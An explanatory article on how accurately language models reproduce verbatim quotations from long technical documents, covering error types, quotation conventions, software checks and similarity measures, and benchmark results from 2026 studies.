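# Verbatim quotation fidelity when language models analyze long technical documents

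## What counts as a verbatim quotation, and how a model produces one

A verbatim quotation is text that a writer presents as a source's own words and that matches the source character for character, except for marked omissions and insertions. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now produce many quotations. When a lawyer uploads a 200-page contract and asks which clauses allow early termination, or an engineer asks what a standard requires of a pressure vessel, the model supports its answer with quoted passages. If the quotations are accurate, the reader can judge the answer without searching the document.

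Readers have good reason to expect the words inside quotation marks to be exact. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), a libel suit over a magazine profile, Justice Kennedy wrote that quotation marks normally indicate that a passage "reproduces the speaker's words verbatim", with no paraphrase or interpretation by the author. He added that quotations let readers assess an author's conclusions for themselves, which is what someone checking a model's analysis of a contract wants to do. But a model normally has no separate operation for quoting. It generates the quoted words by the same process as the sentence around them, and nothing in that process forces the words to match the source.

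### How a model writes a quotation

A language model handles text in tokens, short units such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. The expression "3.5 bar" may be four tokens. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. This limit covers the user's instructions, the source text and whatever the model has written so far.

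The model writes by next-token generation. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one (usually from among the highest scores), and the model computes again with that token added to the text. Take an invented sentence from section 4.3 of an imaginary operating manual:

> The operator shall not restart the pump until the pressure falls below 3.5 bar, except under section 7.2.

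Suppose a model is quoting this sentence and has reached "falls below". The manual is in its context window, so attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, should give the token "3" by far the highest score. But training has also taught the model what sentences about pumps usually contain, and another plausible token sometimes scores higher. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, describe two typical failures when models reproduce a span, meaning a continuous stretch of source text with a definite start and end. The model either drifts partway through and inserts a plausible wrong token, or continues past the end of the span.

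Many documents are too long for the context window or too expensive to process whole, so retrieval selects parts of a document or collection and places only those in the window. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, distinguishes systems that retrieve evidence before the model writes, systems in which the user supplies the evidence in the prompt, and systems that write the answer first and look for evidence afterwards. The order matters for quotation because a model can copy only from text in its window. If retrieval has left a passage out, any "quotation" of it comes from what the model retained in training or from guesswork.

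### Citation, quotation and support

A citation identifies a document or a place in it, and a quotation gives the words found there. The quotation supports the claim it accompanies if those words are enough to establish it. An answer can get any one of these three things right and another wrong.

Research has focused more on citing sources than on quoting them. Schreieder and colleagues found that 75% of the papers in their survey aimed to cite evidence and 13% aimed to quote it; some did both. Most of the evidence in those papers was a whole document or a paragraph, so the reader has to find the relevant line.

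Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, built a system that separates the three. It answers clinical questions from four American medical guidelines, and its instructions require the model to follow each claim with a marker containing a guideline section's identifier and a short passage copied from that section. The researchers first check whether the claim has a marker. Software then searches the cited section for the quoted words. Finally, a second model judges whether the quotation substantiates the claim. It sees only the question, the claim and the quoted words, like a busy clinician who reads the answer without opening the guideline.

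A quotation can be exact and still not support the claim it accompanies. Suppose an answer states that the operator may restart the pump as soon as the pressure is below 3.5 bar, then quotes the whole pump sentence correctly and cites section 4.3. The sentence forbids a restart above that pressure, but it does not establish that low pressure is sufficient, and another section may well require an inspection first. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of models that answer from web searches, replaces a yes-or-no judgment of support with five levels, since a claim may be present in a source but lose a critical qualifier or change direction in the answer.

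Conversely, a loose restatement of the pump rule can support a claim even though it is inaccurate as a quotation. Checking the wording and checking whether the text supports the claim therefore cannot replace each other.

### Kinds of quotation error

The same sentence can go wrong in several ways.

| Kind of error | What the model puts in quotation marks | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic difference | "The operator shall not restart the pump until the pressure falls below 3.5bar, except under Section 7.2." | A space has gone and a capital has appeared; the words are the same. |
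| Altered quotation | "The operator shall not restart the pump until the pressure falls below 5.3 bar, except under section 7.2." | Two digits have changed places. |
| Paraphrase in quotation marks | "The pump must stay off until pressure drops under 3.5 bar, unless section 7.2 applies." | The rule survives in the model's own wording. |
| Passages joined without a mark | "The operator shall not restart the pump under section 7.2." | Eight words have gone from the middle. |
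| Fabricated quotation | "The operator shall record the restart pressure in the maintenance log." | The manual has no such passage. |
| Real words, wrong place | The correct sentence, credited to section 5.3 | The sentence stands in section 4.3. |

Cosmetic differences are mostly harmless, and many come from the layout of the source file. Altered quotations are harder to notice because they read well. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) classifies citation errors from American court filings and plants such errors in real legal briefs to test whether models can find them. What the paper calls a verbatim misquote replaces one or two words with synonyms, so that a dispute which "falls within those carve-outs" becomes one that "resides within those exclusions". The substitution preserves the legal argument but attributes words to a court that it did not write.

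An altered quotation becomes a paraphrase when enough words are substituted, but there is no natural point at which to draw the line. A case from journalism shows how a paraphrase can end up in quotation marks. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica withdrew an article that attributed to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software maintainer, sentences he had never written. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the reporter Benj Edwards said he had accidentally used a ChatGPT paraphrase of Shambaugh's blog instead of a direct quotation. In a fuller statement, which appears in Aftermath's *Story About AI Being Mean Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*, he added that he had pasted the text of the post into ChatGPT and had not checked the quotations in his notes against the original. The wording therefore changed even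 though the model had the source. In Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), the editor called the quotations fabricated. By the table's definitions, a quotation is fabricated only if no passage in the blog corresponds to it; otherwise it is a paraphrase in quotation marks. The distinction matters to someone repairing the system because a paraphrase suggests a failure in copying, while an invention may mean that the model never had the passage.

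A join is deceptive in another way, because every word in it is genuine. In *GRACE*, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) had Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra answer legal questions from Canadian federal statutes and quote the provisions it used. The model often joined separate pieces of a statute and left out the text between them, typically quoting the opening words of a provision and the one subparagraph that applied. *GRACE* treats these as legally valid selective quotations and puts them in a separate category, "assembled". That is reasonable for a provision with a list of alternatives, since a lawyer reads the opening words together with each item in turn. But the join in the pump sentence changes its meaning, because the manual allows an early restart under Section 7.2 and the joined version forbids a restart under that section.

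People also join separate passages in a quotation without marking the omission. In the profile at issue in *Masson*, Masson, a psychoanalyst, recalls a superior urging him to keep quiet about his dismissal because it was the honorable thing to do, and then remarks that the man "had the wrong man". On the tape, between these two statements, Masson is also told that he might be brought back in a few years if he accepted the decision quietly. Masson argued that his retort concerned something quite different from the appeal to honor.

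Searching the whole document won't catch the last kind of error in the table, because the quoted words do appear there. Lawyers cite a precise page or paragraph, called a pincite, and a wrong pincite sends the reader to a page without the quoted words. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) gives an example in which a legal passage quotes a rule about construing contracts against the party that drafted them. The paper pairs the passage with a page that does not contain the rule, taken from a dissent on government contract clauses. OpenAI's GPT-5, acting as the checker, still accepted the page as support.

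### Marks for omissions and insertions

Writers may change a quotation if they show the change, and a few small changes need no mark at all. In *Section 13.7 in the Spotlight* (CMOS Shop Talk, 2015), the staff of the Chicago Manual of Style, a standard American guide for editors, write that changes are not permitted, apart from about half a dozen exceptions, such as turning double quotation marks into single ones. APA style, common in the social sciences, is similar. Royal Roads University tells its students that they may change the case of the first letter, the type of quotation mark and some closing punctuation without marking the change, provided the meaning stays the same.

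An ellipsis, a row of spaced points, marks an omission. In APA style, three points mark an omission within a sentence and four mark one between sentences. Royal Roads University notes that APA requires no points at the ends of a quotation, whereas the legal examples in CM Law Library Blog's *Ellipses & Omissions* mark a missing ending. If a source follows "below 3.5 bar" with an exception, a quotation that stops there satisfies APA without showing that anything was cut. Legal style would have "below 3.5 bar . . . .", which would prompt a careful reader to check the source. If the source contains its own ellipses, The Chicago Manual of Style suggests putting any the editor adds in square brackets.

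Square brackets otherwise enclose the quoting writer's own words or letters. In "The operator shall not restart the [feedwater] pump", the manual has only "the pump" and the writer has added "feedwater". Brackets can mark a substitution as well as an addition, according to The Chicago Manual of Style's *Quotations and Dialogue*, so they do not always show whether the source had another word there. Legal writers also bracket a changed capital, as in "[t]he operator". The Chicago Manual of Style's *Capitalization* requires this only where capitals are part of the subject, which it calls rare outside legal documents and textual criticism.

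American legal citation rules have recently loosened. The current edition of the Bluebook, the main citation manual, lets writers remove brackets, ellipses, internal quotation marks and citations, change capitals without brackets, and add the note "(citation modified)", according to The Bluebook's *Twenty-Second Edition Information*. This makes quotations easier to read. But the note covers the whole quotation, so readers can't tell where the changes are.

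Marking an omission does not guarantee that it is fair. "The operator shall not restart the pump . . . except under section 7.2" follows the conventions, but it omits the pressure condition and so states a much stricter rule than the manual does.

### Why technical documents are unforgiving

In *Masson*, the Court treated an altered quotation as false for libel purposes only if the alteration materially changed the meaning. One reason was that reporters have to supply punctuation and tidy rambling remarks when they turn speech into print. That reason doesn't apply to a model quoting a technical standard, because the source is already in writing. Small differences of wording in a technical document also often change its meaning.

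Defined terms are the clearest case. A Canadian statute that Xu and colleagues use as an example forbids a "non-Canadian" to buy residential property, and its definition of the term includes corporations formed outside Canada. Replacing the term with "foreigner" would seem to exclude those corporations. Capitalization can matter too, because many contracts write "Operator" for a named party and "operator" for anyone who runs the equipment. Verbs of obligation are equally sensitive to changes, because in many standards "shall" introduces a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

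Negations and exceptions are short and easy to lose. Without "not", the pump sentence is nearly meaningless as a safety rule. An exception may not be in the quoted sentence at all. The Canadian ban is in subsection (1) of its section, but subsection (4) lets foreign states buy property for diplomatic purposes, so even an exact quotation of the ban would mislead an embassy.

A reader can often correct a garbled word from the words around it, but not a wrong number, because "5.3 bar" looks as plausible as "3.5 bar". Copying the wrong unit also changes the value, since 3.5 psi is less than a fourteenth of 3.5 bar. The document's version number matters too, because a sentence copied exactly from last year's edition may no longer be in force. Zhang and colleagues point out that a single wrong character in a string such as a software access key can stop a program from running.

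Repeated wording in contracts and manuals can also cause misquotation. The imaginary manual might use the same sentence for the standby pump, except that the pressure is 2.5 bar. A model that starts copying one sentence and finishes with the other produces a fluent but wrong rule, even though both halves appear in the manual.

### From file to finished quotation

Several programs handle the text before a reader sees it in quotation marks, and an error can enter at each step.

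1. Software converts the file, often a PDF or a scan, into plain text. For the clinical system in *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang and colleagues divided each guideline into one text file per section and had a model, GPT-4o, transcribe the figures and tables. The answering model works from this text and never from the printed page. If the conversion loses a decimal point, the model may copy "35 bar" without a slip, and the quotation will match the converted text while misstating the manual.

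2. Other software may divide the text and retrieve the parts that seem relevant. Xu and colleagues cut long statutes at their main headings to fit a model's context window, which can leave a provision in one piece and the definitions it depends on in another.

3. The selected text enters the context window beside the instructions. It may be one page or several hundred, and the passage to be quoted may lie anywhere in it, perhaps among others that resemble it.

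4. The model finds the passage and reproduces it token by token. Drift, overrun and unmarked joins arise here.

5. Prompts and earlier training influence that step. An instruction to copy exactly makes copying more likely without enforcing it, and a model with a strong habit of summarizing may tidy the wording anyway.

6. Some systems add software that does enforce it. Constrained decoding restricts the tokens a model may produce next, for example to those that continue a passage of the source. Other systems have the model point to a span, which ordinary code then copies, or compare the finished quotation with the source and reject a mismatch.

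7. A reader receives the claim and the quotation together and has to decide whether the words bear the claim out. In a law office or an audit team that reader may sign a document that relies on them.

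## How a quotation is checked against its source

Ordinary software can determine whether quoted words appear in a source without interpreting them. It extracts the quoted text, opens the document or section that the answer cites, removes typographic differences between them, and searches for the quotation. Most of the difficulty comes from quotations that almost match.

### Extracting the quotation and opening the source

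Quotation marks don't reliably show where a quotation begins and ends. Engineers write 6" for a six-inch pipe, lawyers put defined terms in quotation marks, and one quotation may contain another. A fixed format makes quotations easier to extract. In the clinical system described in *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang and colleagues had models enclose each marker in double braces and put a vertical bar before the quotation, so a few lines of code can separate the parts.

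When quotations appear in free text, a second model may have to extract them, and it may miscopy them. Liu and colleagues used a model to extract quotations for the legal test set of *Who Checks the Citations?*, and they required everything it extracted to appear verbatim in the brief. Matching a very short quotation shows little, because almost any manual contains the words "the pump". Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) set a minimum of 20 characters for quoted evidence in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*.

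The program then looks for the source. A failed lookup does not prove that a citation is false. The briefs that Liu and colleagues collected contained 27,949 distinct citations, and CourtListener, a free database of American court decisions, had no match for 2,854 of them. Most of the unmatched citations used the numbering of commercial databases. In one run, an AI agent found nothing when it looked up a Supreme Court decision by page 608, where the quoted words were supposed to be, but it found the decision when it used page 599, where the decision begins. The program therefore needs to report "source not found" separately from "words not found".

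### Making the two texts comparable

Normalization converts the quotation and its source to a common form before the search. Zhang and colleagues' clinical checker accepts a quotation that matches character for character, either before or after normalization. Its normalization step converts text to lower case, replaces curly quotation marks and the various dashes with their plain keyboard equivalents, and reduces every run of spaces and line breaks to one space. It also strips the guideline's reference markers, list bullets and table markup.

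A quotation and its source can look identical on screen but be stored differently. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, lets a file store "é" either as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. The Unicode Consortium tells programmers to treat such pairs as equal and defines two forms, NFC and NFD, to which both texts can be converted before they are compared. Two looser forms, NFKC and NFKD, are risky for technical text because they also erase distinctions such as superscripts, turning "10² bar" into "102 bar".

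Even a careful list of replacements misses some harmless differences. Suppose the printed manual from the earlier example splits the word "pressure" across two lines. The converted text may then contain "pres-", a line break and "sure", so a correct quotation of the pump sentence fails the check. Replacing the line break with a space still leaves the hyphen. A checker can delete a line-end hyphen between letters, but it should also try the version with the hyphen, since "re-sign" and "resign" are different verbs. It has to keep a hyphen between digits, or "10-15 bar" becomes "1015 bar".

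The way a database stores text can also make accurate quotations fail a check. Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, searched an encyclopedia of tropical species for 5.4 million short passages that a model had quoted as evidence for facts such as a plant's minimum temperature. The search found 90.1% of them. Wang attributes the failures to the test, because the searched text had a backslash before every quotation mark, which prevented passages containing quotation marks from matching, and because about 246,000 quotations came from fields outside that text. Those fields can explain at most 46% of the 536,000 failures, and Wang's figures do not show how many of the other 290,000 or so are real misquotations.

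Normalization can also hide differences that matter. Converting text to lower case erases the distinction that many contracts draw between "Operator" and "operator". It is safer to report exact and normalized matches separately, as Zhang and colleagues do. The second category can be large. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 44.8% of quotations matched exactly and another 23.9% matched only after normalization.

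### Searching around ellipses and brackets

The basic test is whether the quotation is a substring of the source, meaning that it appears there as one unbroken run of characters. A quotation can pass this test and still be incomplete. "The operator shall not restart the pump" is a substring of the rule, but it omits the pressure condition. A benchmark that prescribes the span to copy can be stricter. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang and colleagues counted an output as correct only if it was identical to the required span, so a model that stopped early or ran on failed. A checker can't use this measure for ordinary analysis, because nobody has fixed in advance how much the model should quote.

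A quotation with an ellipsis is not one unbroken run. The clinical checker splits it at the ellipsis and requires the fragments to occur in the cited section in their original order. It ignores fragments shorter than ten characters, and at least two longer ones must remain. This "elided" rule lets some bad quotations through:

- "The operator shall not restart the pump ... under section 7.2" passes, although it misstates the rule just as the unmarked join does.
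- "until the pressure falls below ... 5.3 bar ... except under section 7.2" also passes, because the fragment with the wrong figure has only seven characters.

A stricter checker would test every fragment, however short, and show the reader the words that each ellipsis replaces.

Legal quotation has further conventions, which Liu and colleagues wrote into the instructions for their citation-checking agents. Only words inside quotation marks count as quoted, even if the rest of the sentence paraphrases the same court. An ellipsis permits only the omission of intervening text. The agents leave any word containing brackets out of the search, so if a quotation opens with "[W]here Congress", they search from "Congress" onward. If any other visible part of the quotation is missing from the opinion, the whole sentence counts as an error.

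The checker has to ignore bracketed words when it compares a quotation with its source, but this creates another loophole. Suppose the manual contains "The operator shall not restart the pump" and the model quotes it as "The operator shall [then] restart the pump". The quotation passes because the words on either side of the bracket are in the manual, even though "[then]" has replaced "not". Here too, the checker should show the source text at that point.

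The agents are also instructed to check page numbers. The stored opinions contain markers where each printed page begins, and the search tool removes them before searching so that a quotation running across two pages can still match. It then gives the page or pages where the match appears. If a quotation runs across two pages, a citation to either is correct, but a genuine quotation credited to any other page counts as an error. Some opinions have no markers, and for these the agent checks only the wording.

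### Measuring a near miss

When the exact search fails, the program can compute a similarity score to measure how closely the quotation matches the source. Four measures are common. In their formulas, q is the quotation and s is the source passage.

Edit distance, in its usual form, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. A program computes it by filling a grid, where D(i, j) is the distance between the first i characters of q and the first j characters of s:

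D(i, j) = min[ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c ]

Here c is 0 if the two characters at that point are the same and 1 if they differ. The edges of the grid are D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. The last cell gives the distance d, and dividing by the length of the longer text produces a similarity:

similarity = 1 − d / max(|q|, |s|)

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score is 2L / (|q| + |s|), where L is the number of words in that subsequence and |q| and |s| are now lengths in words.

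Token-overlap F1 ignores word order. If a quotation q and its source text s share m words, counting repeats, precision is P = m / |q|, recall is R = m / |s|, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where |q| and |s| are the lengths of the texts in words. A related measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct words the texts share by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined.

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or characters. N-gram overlap is the fraction of n-grams in the quotation q that also occur in the source text s.

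The pump sentence has 105 characters and 18 words. The table shows scores for five inaccurate copies of it. The three word-based measures ignore capitals and punctuation.

| Change to the pump sentence | Edit similarity | Longest common subsequence | Token-overlap F1 | Three-word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3.5bar" and "Section" (harmless) | 98.1% | 91.4% | 91.4% | 80.0% |
| "5.3 bar" for "3.5 bar" | 98.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 81.3% |
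| "not" dropped | 96.2% | 97.1% | 97.1% | 86.7% |
| "7.2 bar" and "section 3.5" | 96.2% | 88.9% | 100% | 75.0% |
| "until" through "except" dropped | 55.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 75.0% |

Dropping "not" and the space after it takes four edits, so the similarity is 1 − 4/105, or about 96%. The sentence passes a 90% threshold even though its meaning is reversed. Swapping two digits takes two edits, as many as the harmless changes in the first row. The word measures do worse, because the missing space in the harmless copy joins two words into one, and that copy scores below the one without "not". No threshold on any of the four measures would accept the first row and reject all the others.

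*According to* (Weller, Marone and colleagues, 2023) introduced QUIP-Score, an early n-gram measure of quotation in language models. It is the share of an answer's 25-character sequences that occur anywhere in a large body of text such as Wikipedia. The paper used it to study how much models repeat from their training data when they are given no document. Whole Wikipedia pages scored 99.9%, and documents from a mixed collection scored about 17%.

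QUIP-Score measures overlap with a corpus, so it can't show that a quotation matches a particular passage. The index records whether a sequence occurs but not where, so the pieces of a high-scoring answer may come from many articles. The pump sentence without "not" would score about 77% against a corpus containing the manual. The score also changes with capitalization and spacing. When Weller and colleagues read 50 answers from each quarter of the scale, they found false statements in 6% of the top quarter's answers.

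### Approximate matching to locate, exact matching to accept

Similarity scores help find the passage a model was probably quoting. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) uses edit distance counted in tokens. The program looks for a stretch of the source that differs from the model's output by at most 15% of its length and at most ten tokens, and discards the output if there is none. Counted in words, the pump sentence without "not" is one edit away from the original, so the program would find the right place in the manual. *TimeStampEval* (2025), which locates quotations in transcripts, also narrows the search with approximate matching, then gives the few remaining snippets to a language model that picks the quotation's start and end.

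*Understanding before verifying* (2026) tries three tests in turn to match each sentence of a model's evidence to a sentence in the source. It first looks for identical text, then checks whether one sentence contains the other, and finally compares the words by Jaccard similarity and recall. Fewer than 0.1% of the model's sentences fail all three. The last test exists to catch paraphrases, so the sentences that pass can be located in the source but are not necessarily accurate quotations.

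Some systems accept quotations that match the source only approximately. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses how new a research paper's contributions are, compares a quotation with its source by the ratio 2M/T, in which M counts the tokens that match and T adds the two texts' lengths in tokens. It treats a quotation as verified if a confidence score exceeds 0.6. By the ratio alone, even the last copy in the table would pass, at 71%. *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026), a study of biblical allusions in McCarthy's novels, verifies quotations from the King James Bible by searching for four-word fragments. If one matching fragment is enough, any of the altered pump sentences would pass, because each keeps a run such as "The operator shall not" or "until the pressure falls". These checks can show that a related passage exists, which may be enough for a literary survey.

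Raising the similarity threshold reduces false matches but rejects more genuine ones. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) tested three thresholds on the titles of 115 citations from model output. Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% reduced the number of invented citations that passed from 24 to 8, but increased the number of genuine citations rejected from 1 to 3. A threshold of 95% was no more accurate overall, because it rejected more genuine titles with small variations such as a missing subtitle. The 90% threshold was a sensible compromise for titles, which only have to identify a paper, but a quotation has to reproduce every word.

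In practice, a program should use approximate matching to locate a passage and exact matching, after a stated normalization, to accept the quotation. Once the program has located the passage, it can also show the reader how the quotation differs from it or, as Yeginbergen and colleagues do, substitute the source's own words.

### Sorting the failures

A quotation that fails the exact search may have one of several faults, and the program can test for them in order:

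1. It searches the rest of the document. A match there means real words credited to the wrong place.

2. It tries to divide the quotation into pieces that occur in the cited section in order. If this works, the model has left something out without a mark, and the program prints the missing words. For the sentence without "not", it prints "not".

3. It looks for the closest passage by edit distance. If there is a close one, the quotation is probably altered, and a word-by-word comparison shows where.

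4. If no passage is close, the quotation may be a loose paraphrase or a fabrication. Someone has to read the likely passages to tell which.

A few cases are arguable. Liu and colleagues found that some briefs in their test set already differed slightly in style from the source, such as "factchecking" for "fact checking". They made these cases optional, so a model gained credit for flagging one and lost none for not flagging it.

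### What to count

Suppose a model writes ten answers containing 50 claims. It attaches a quotation to 40 of the claims, and four of the quotations are wrong, each in a different answer. The error rate is 10% of quotations, 8% of claims or 40% of answers. If all ten answers concern one contract, it is also 100% of documents. All of these figures are correct, but a lawyer who sends out whole answers needs the 40% figure.

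The first figure leaves out the ten claims without a quotation. A model could improve its score by quoting only when the passage is short and easy, so omitted quotations need their own count. Zhang and colleagues therefore report two rates in the clinical study. The verbatim compliance rate is the share of the model's quotations that pass, and citation coverage is the share of all claims that have a quotation. Yeginbergen and colleagues found that models often left out citations on yes-or-no questions, which inflated their scores until the software required a citation.

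Coverage depends on which claims each quotation is credited to. Zhang and colleagues normally credit a quotation only to the nearest claim before it. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put its quotations at the end of an answer, and its coverage under this rule was 49.6%. Crediting each quotation to up to five preceding claims raised coverage to 86.3% for the same answers.

Wang counts refusals separately. The model considered 10.8 million possible facts and declined to give a value for 37.5% of them. The program rejected another 9.5% because the quoted evidence was not in the source. Those rejections make up 15.1% of the cases in which the model gave a value. The 9.5% figure describes the output of the whole process, so 15.1% is a better guide to how far to trust the model when it answers.

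Invented sources also complicate the count of misquotations. Under the rules of Liu and colleagues, a citation to a nonexistent case is one error, and the agent does not list the quotations attributed to that case, so the count omits some of the worst misquotations.

### How much a clean result proves

Software can check every quotation in a finished report, so there is no need to estimate how many are accurate. Statistical estimates are needed when someone checks a sample by hand or uses past results to predict how a system will perform on the next document.

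If the true error rate is p and the checks are independent, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%. For 300 checks:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a check of 300 quotations finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. For any large sample of n quotations with no errors, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Wang read 100 quotations and found that all of them supported the recorded facts. He reports a lower bound of 96.3%, so up to 3.7% might not support them. His limit is higher than the 3% given by 3/n because he uses a two-sided interval.

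Even a 1% error rate gives a report with 50 quotations about a 40% chance of containing at least one error. This calculation assumes that the quotations are independent, but quotations from the same file often aren't. For example, a test of 300 quotations from three contracts gives little evidence of how the system will handle a fourth contract with a different layout.

### What to leave to a language model

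A language model is useful as a judge for questions about meaning. It can identify which sentences of an answer make a claim and whether the quoted words support that claim. It can also help decide whether an ellipsis has removed an important condition, or whether a quotation that does not match its source is a paraphrase or an invention.

Zhang and colleagues use a judge for the first two of these tasks. They compared its verdicts on support with those of two human annotators on 70 cases, measuring agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.86 between the judge and one annotator, 0.81 between the judge and the other, and 0.85 between the two annotators. That is about as much agreement as one could expect from the judge, but the sample was small and both annotators were study authors.

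A substring search, rather than the judge model, should determine whether the quoted words are in the source. The search gives the same answer every time and detects a single wrong digit, which a model may miss. Even an agent with a search tool can abandon a correct result. In 8% of its runs on the legal test set, GPT-5 found a match in an opinion and then searched the same opinion again with slightly different wording. When the second search failed, the agent sometimes began to treat the quotation it had already found as doubtful.

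## How often models misquote

Published error rates for quotations by language models range from zero to more than 90%, mostly because researchers set different tasks and counted different things as errors. The better models of 2026 almost never misquote when they pick a short passage from a few sections of clean text. But one of those models gets nearly half of its answers wrong when it has to reproduce particular contract clauses in full and in a fixed format.

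### Short quotations that the model chooses

The broadest comparison of models is the clinical study, *Verifiable by Construction* (September 2026), in which Zhang and colleagues put the same 222 questions to fourteen models from six companies. GPT-4o mini wrote three questions from each of 74 subsections of four clinical guidelines. One asks for a fact, one describes a patient, and one asks how to discuss the matter with a patient. A retrieval step chose about four guideline sections for each question. The researchers ran it once and gave every model the same sections, so differences in retrieval could not affect the comparison. Each model had to answer in two or three sentences and attach a short quotation to every claim.

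In the table, "exact match" is the share of quotations that match the cited section character for character. "Passed the check" is the verbatim compliance rate, which also includes quotations that match after normalization or under the ellipsis rule.

| Model | Quotations | Exact match | Passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,065 | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 682 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
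| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 702 | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 717 | 93.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 673 | 96.7% | 99.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 845 | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 715 | 96.9% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 724 | 94.6% | 98.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 807 | 90.0% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 960 | 94.3% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 676 | 88.5% | 94.5% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 713 | 61.7% | 78.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 783 | 44.8% | 69.0% |
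| GPT-4.1 mini | 450 | 55.8% | 66.2% |

Neither perfect score is the result of rounding, because one failed quotation among 682 or 1,065 would have given 99.9%. By the 3/n rule, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Zhang and colleagues also ran every model two more times. In the third run, 98.6% of Claude Opus 5's claims had a quotation but only 98.5% had one that passed, so at least one quotation failed.

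GLM-4.7 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini produced roughly 550 of the 670 or so failures among 10,512 quotations, as estimated from the percentages. The other eleven models failed on about 1.4% of their quotations. At that rate, a report with 50 quotations would have about an even chance of containing at least one failure, if the errors are independent. GPT-5.4 wrote about four quotations per answer, so its 25 or so failures could affect as many as 11% of its answers.

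The three weak models are all small, but size can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 mini is also small and did better than GPT-5.4. GPT-4.1 mini was the only model in the test that does not reason before it answers. The weak models also had trouble with the citation format. Some answers from GLM-4.7 Flash had no citations at all, and Claude Haiku 4.5 often put quoted evidence directly into its answers, where the prompt called for claims in ordinary prose. Part of the problem may therefore be that these models generally have difficulty following a long list of formatting rules.

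Quotations that matched only after normalization mostly had harmless differences from the source, such as a missing reference number in the middle of a sentence. They made up 6.0% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's quotations. Quotations that failed even after normalization are harder to interpret because the program searched only the cited section. A genuine sentence credited to a neighboring section failed just as an invented one did, and the published rates do not separate the two.

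Conditions in this study were favorable. Each question had an answer somewhere in the guidelines, and Zhang and colleagues describe the setting as close to a best case. The quotations were also short, averaging 108 to 208 characters depending on the model (the pump sentence has 105). In a further test, the researchers asked for a passage that supports every point of the claim, and the quotations grew by about a quarter. They report that compliance hardly changed, which is true of most models, but for GPT-5 mini the share of claims whose quotations all failed rose from 0.9% to 4.8%. One of its ordinary runs had already reached 2.3%, so chance may explain some of the increase.

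Even so, the quotations that Claude Opus 5 copied so accurately fully supported only 37.1% of its claims.

### Passages that the researchers prescribe

A different team, also led by a Zhang, took the choice of passage away from the model. In *When Copying Is Hard* (October 2026), Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark in which each task has one correct output. It has four parts:

- **Contracts (141 test items).** The source is part of a contract filed with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission. The instruction names several clauses by their headings and asks for the full text of each in JSON, a text format with labeled fields. The model has to keep the headings, wording, line breaks and indentation.
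- **Scientific papers (145 items).** The model has to return a passage that gives a particular detail, such as a laboratory procedure. The instruction supplies the section title and the passage's opening words.
- **Code (229 items).** The model briefly explains a block of Python code and then quotes it.
- **Random strings (250 items).** The model reproduces a long imitation of an encryption key.

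Before comparing an output with the reference answer, the researchers remove blank lines and any spaces at the beginning and end. For code, they also ignore a uniform shift in indentation. They count the whole output as wrong if it differs in any other way.

| Model | Contracts | Papers | Code | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.03% | 77.24% | 97.38% | 99.20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41.84% | 80.00% | 90.83% | 78.40% |
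| GPT-4.1 nano | 33.33% | 80.00% | 65.50% | 81.20% |
| Ministral-8B | 19.15% | 41.38% | 96.07% | 42.80% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.31% | 77.24% | 80.35% | 67.20% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.67% | 68.28% | 54.15% | 53.60% |
| Ministral-8B, fine-tuned | 98.58% | 92.41% | 99.56% | 98.00% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 96.45% | 94.48% | 97.82% | 90.00% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 90.07% | 84.83% | 97.38% | 56.00% |

On contracts, the best model without fine-tuning got 79 of 141 outputs right (56%). With a sample of that size, its true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 64%. The three small open-weight models got between 8 and 27 right.

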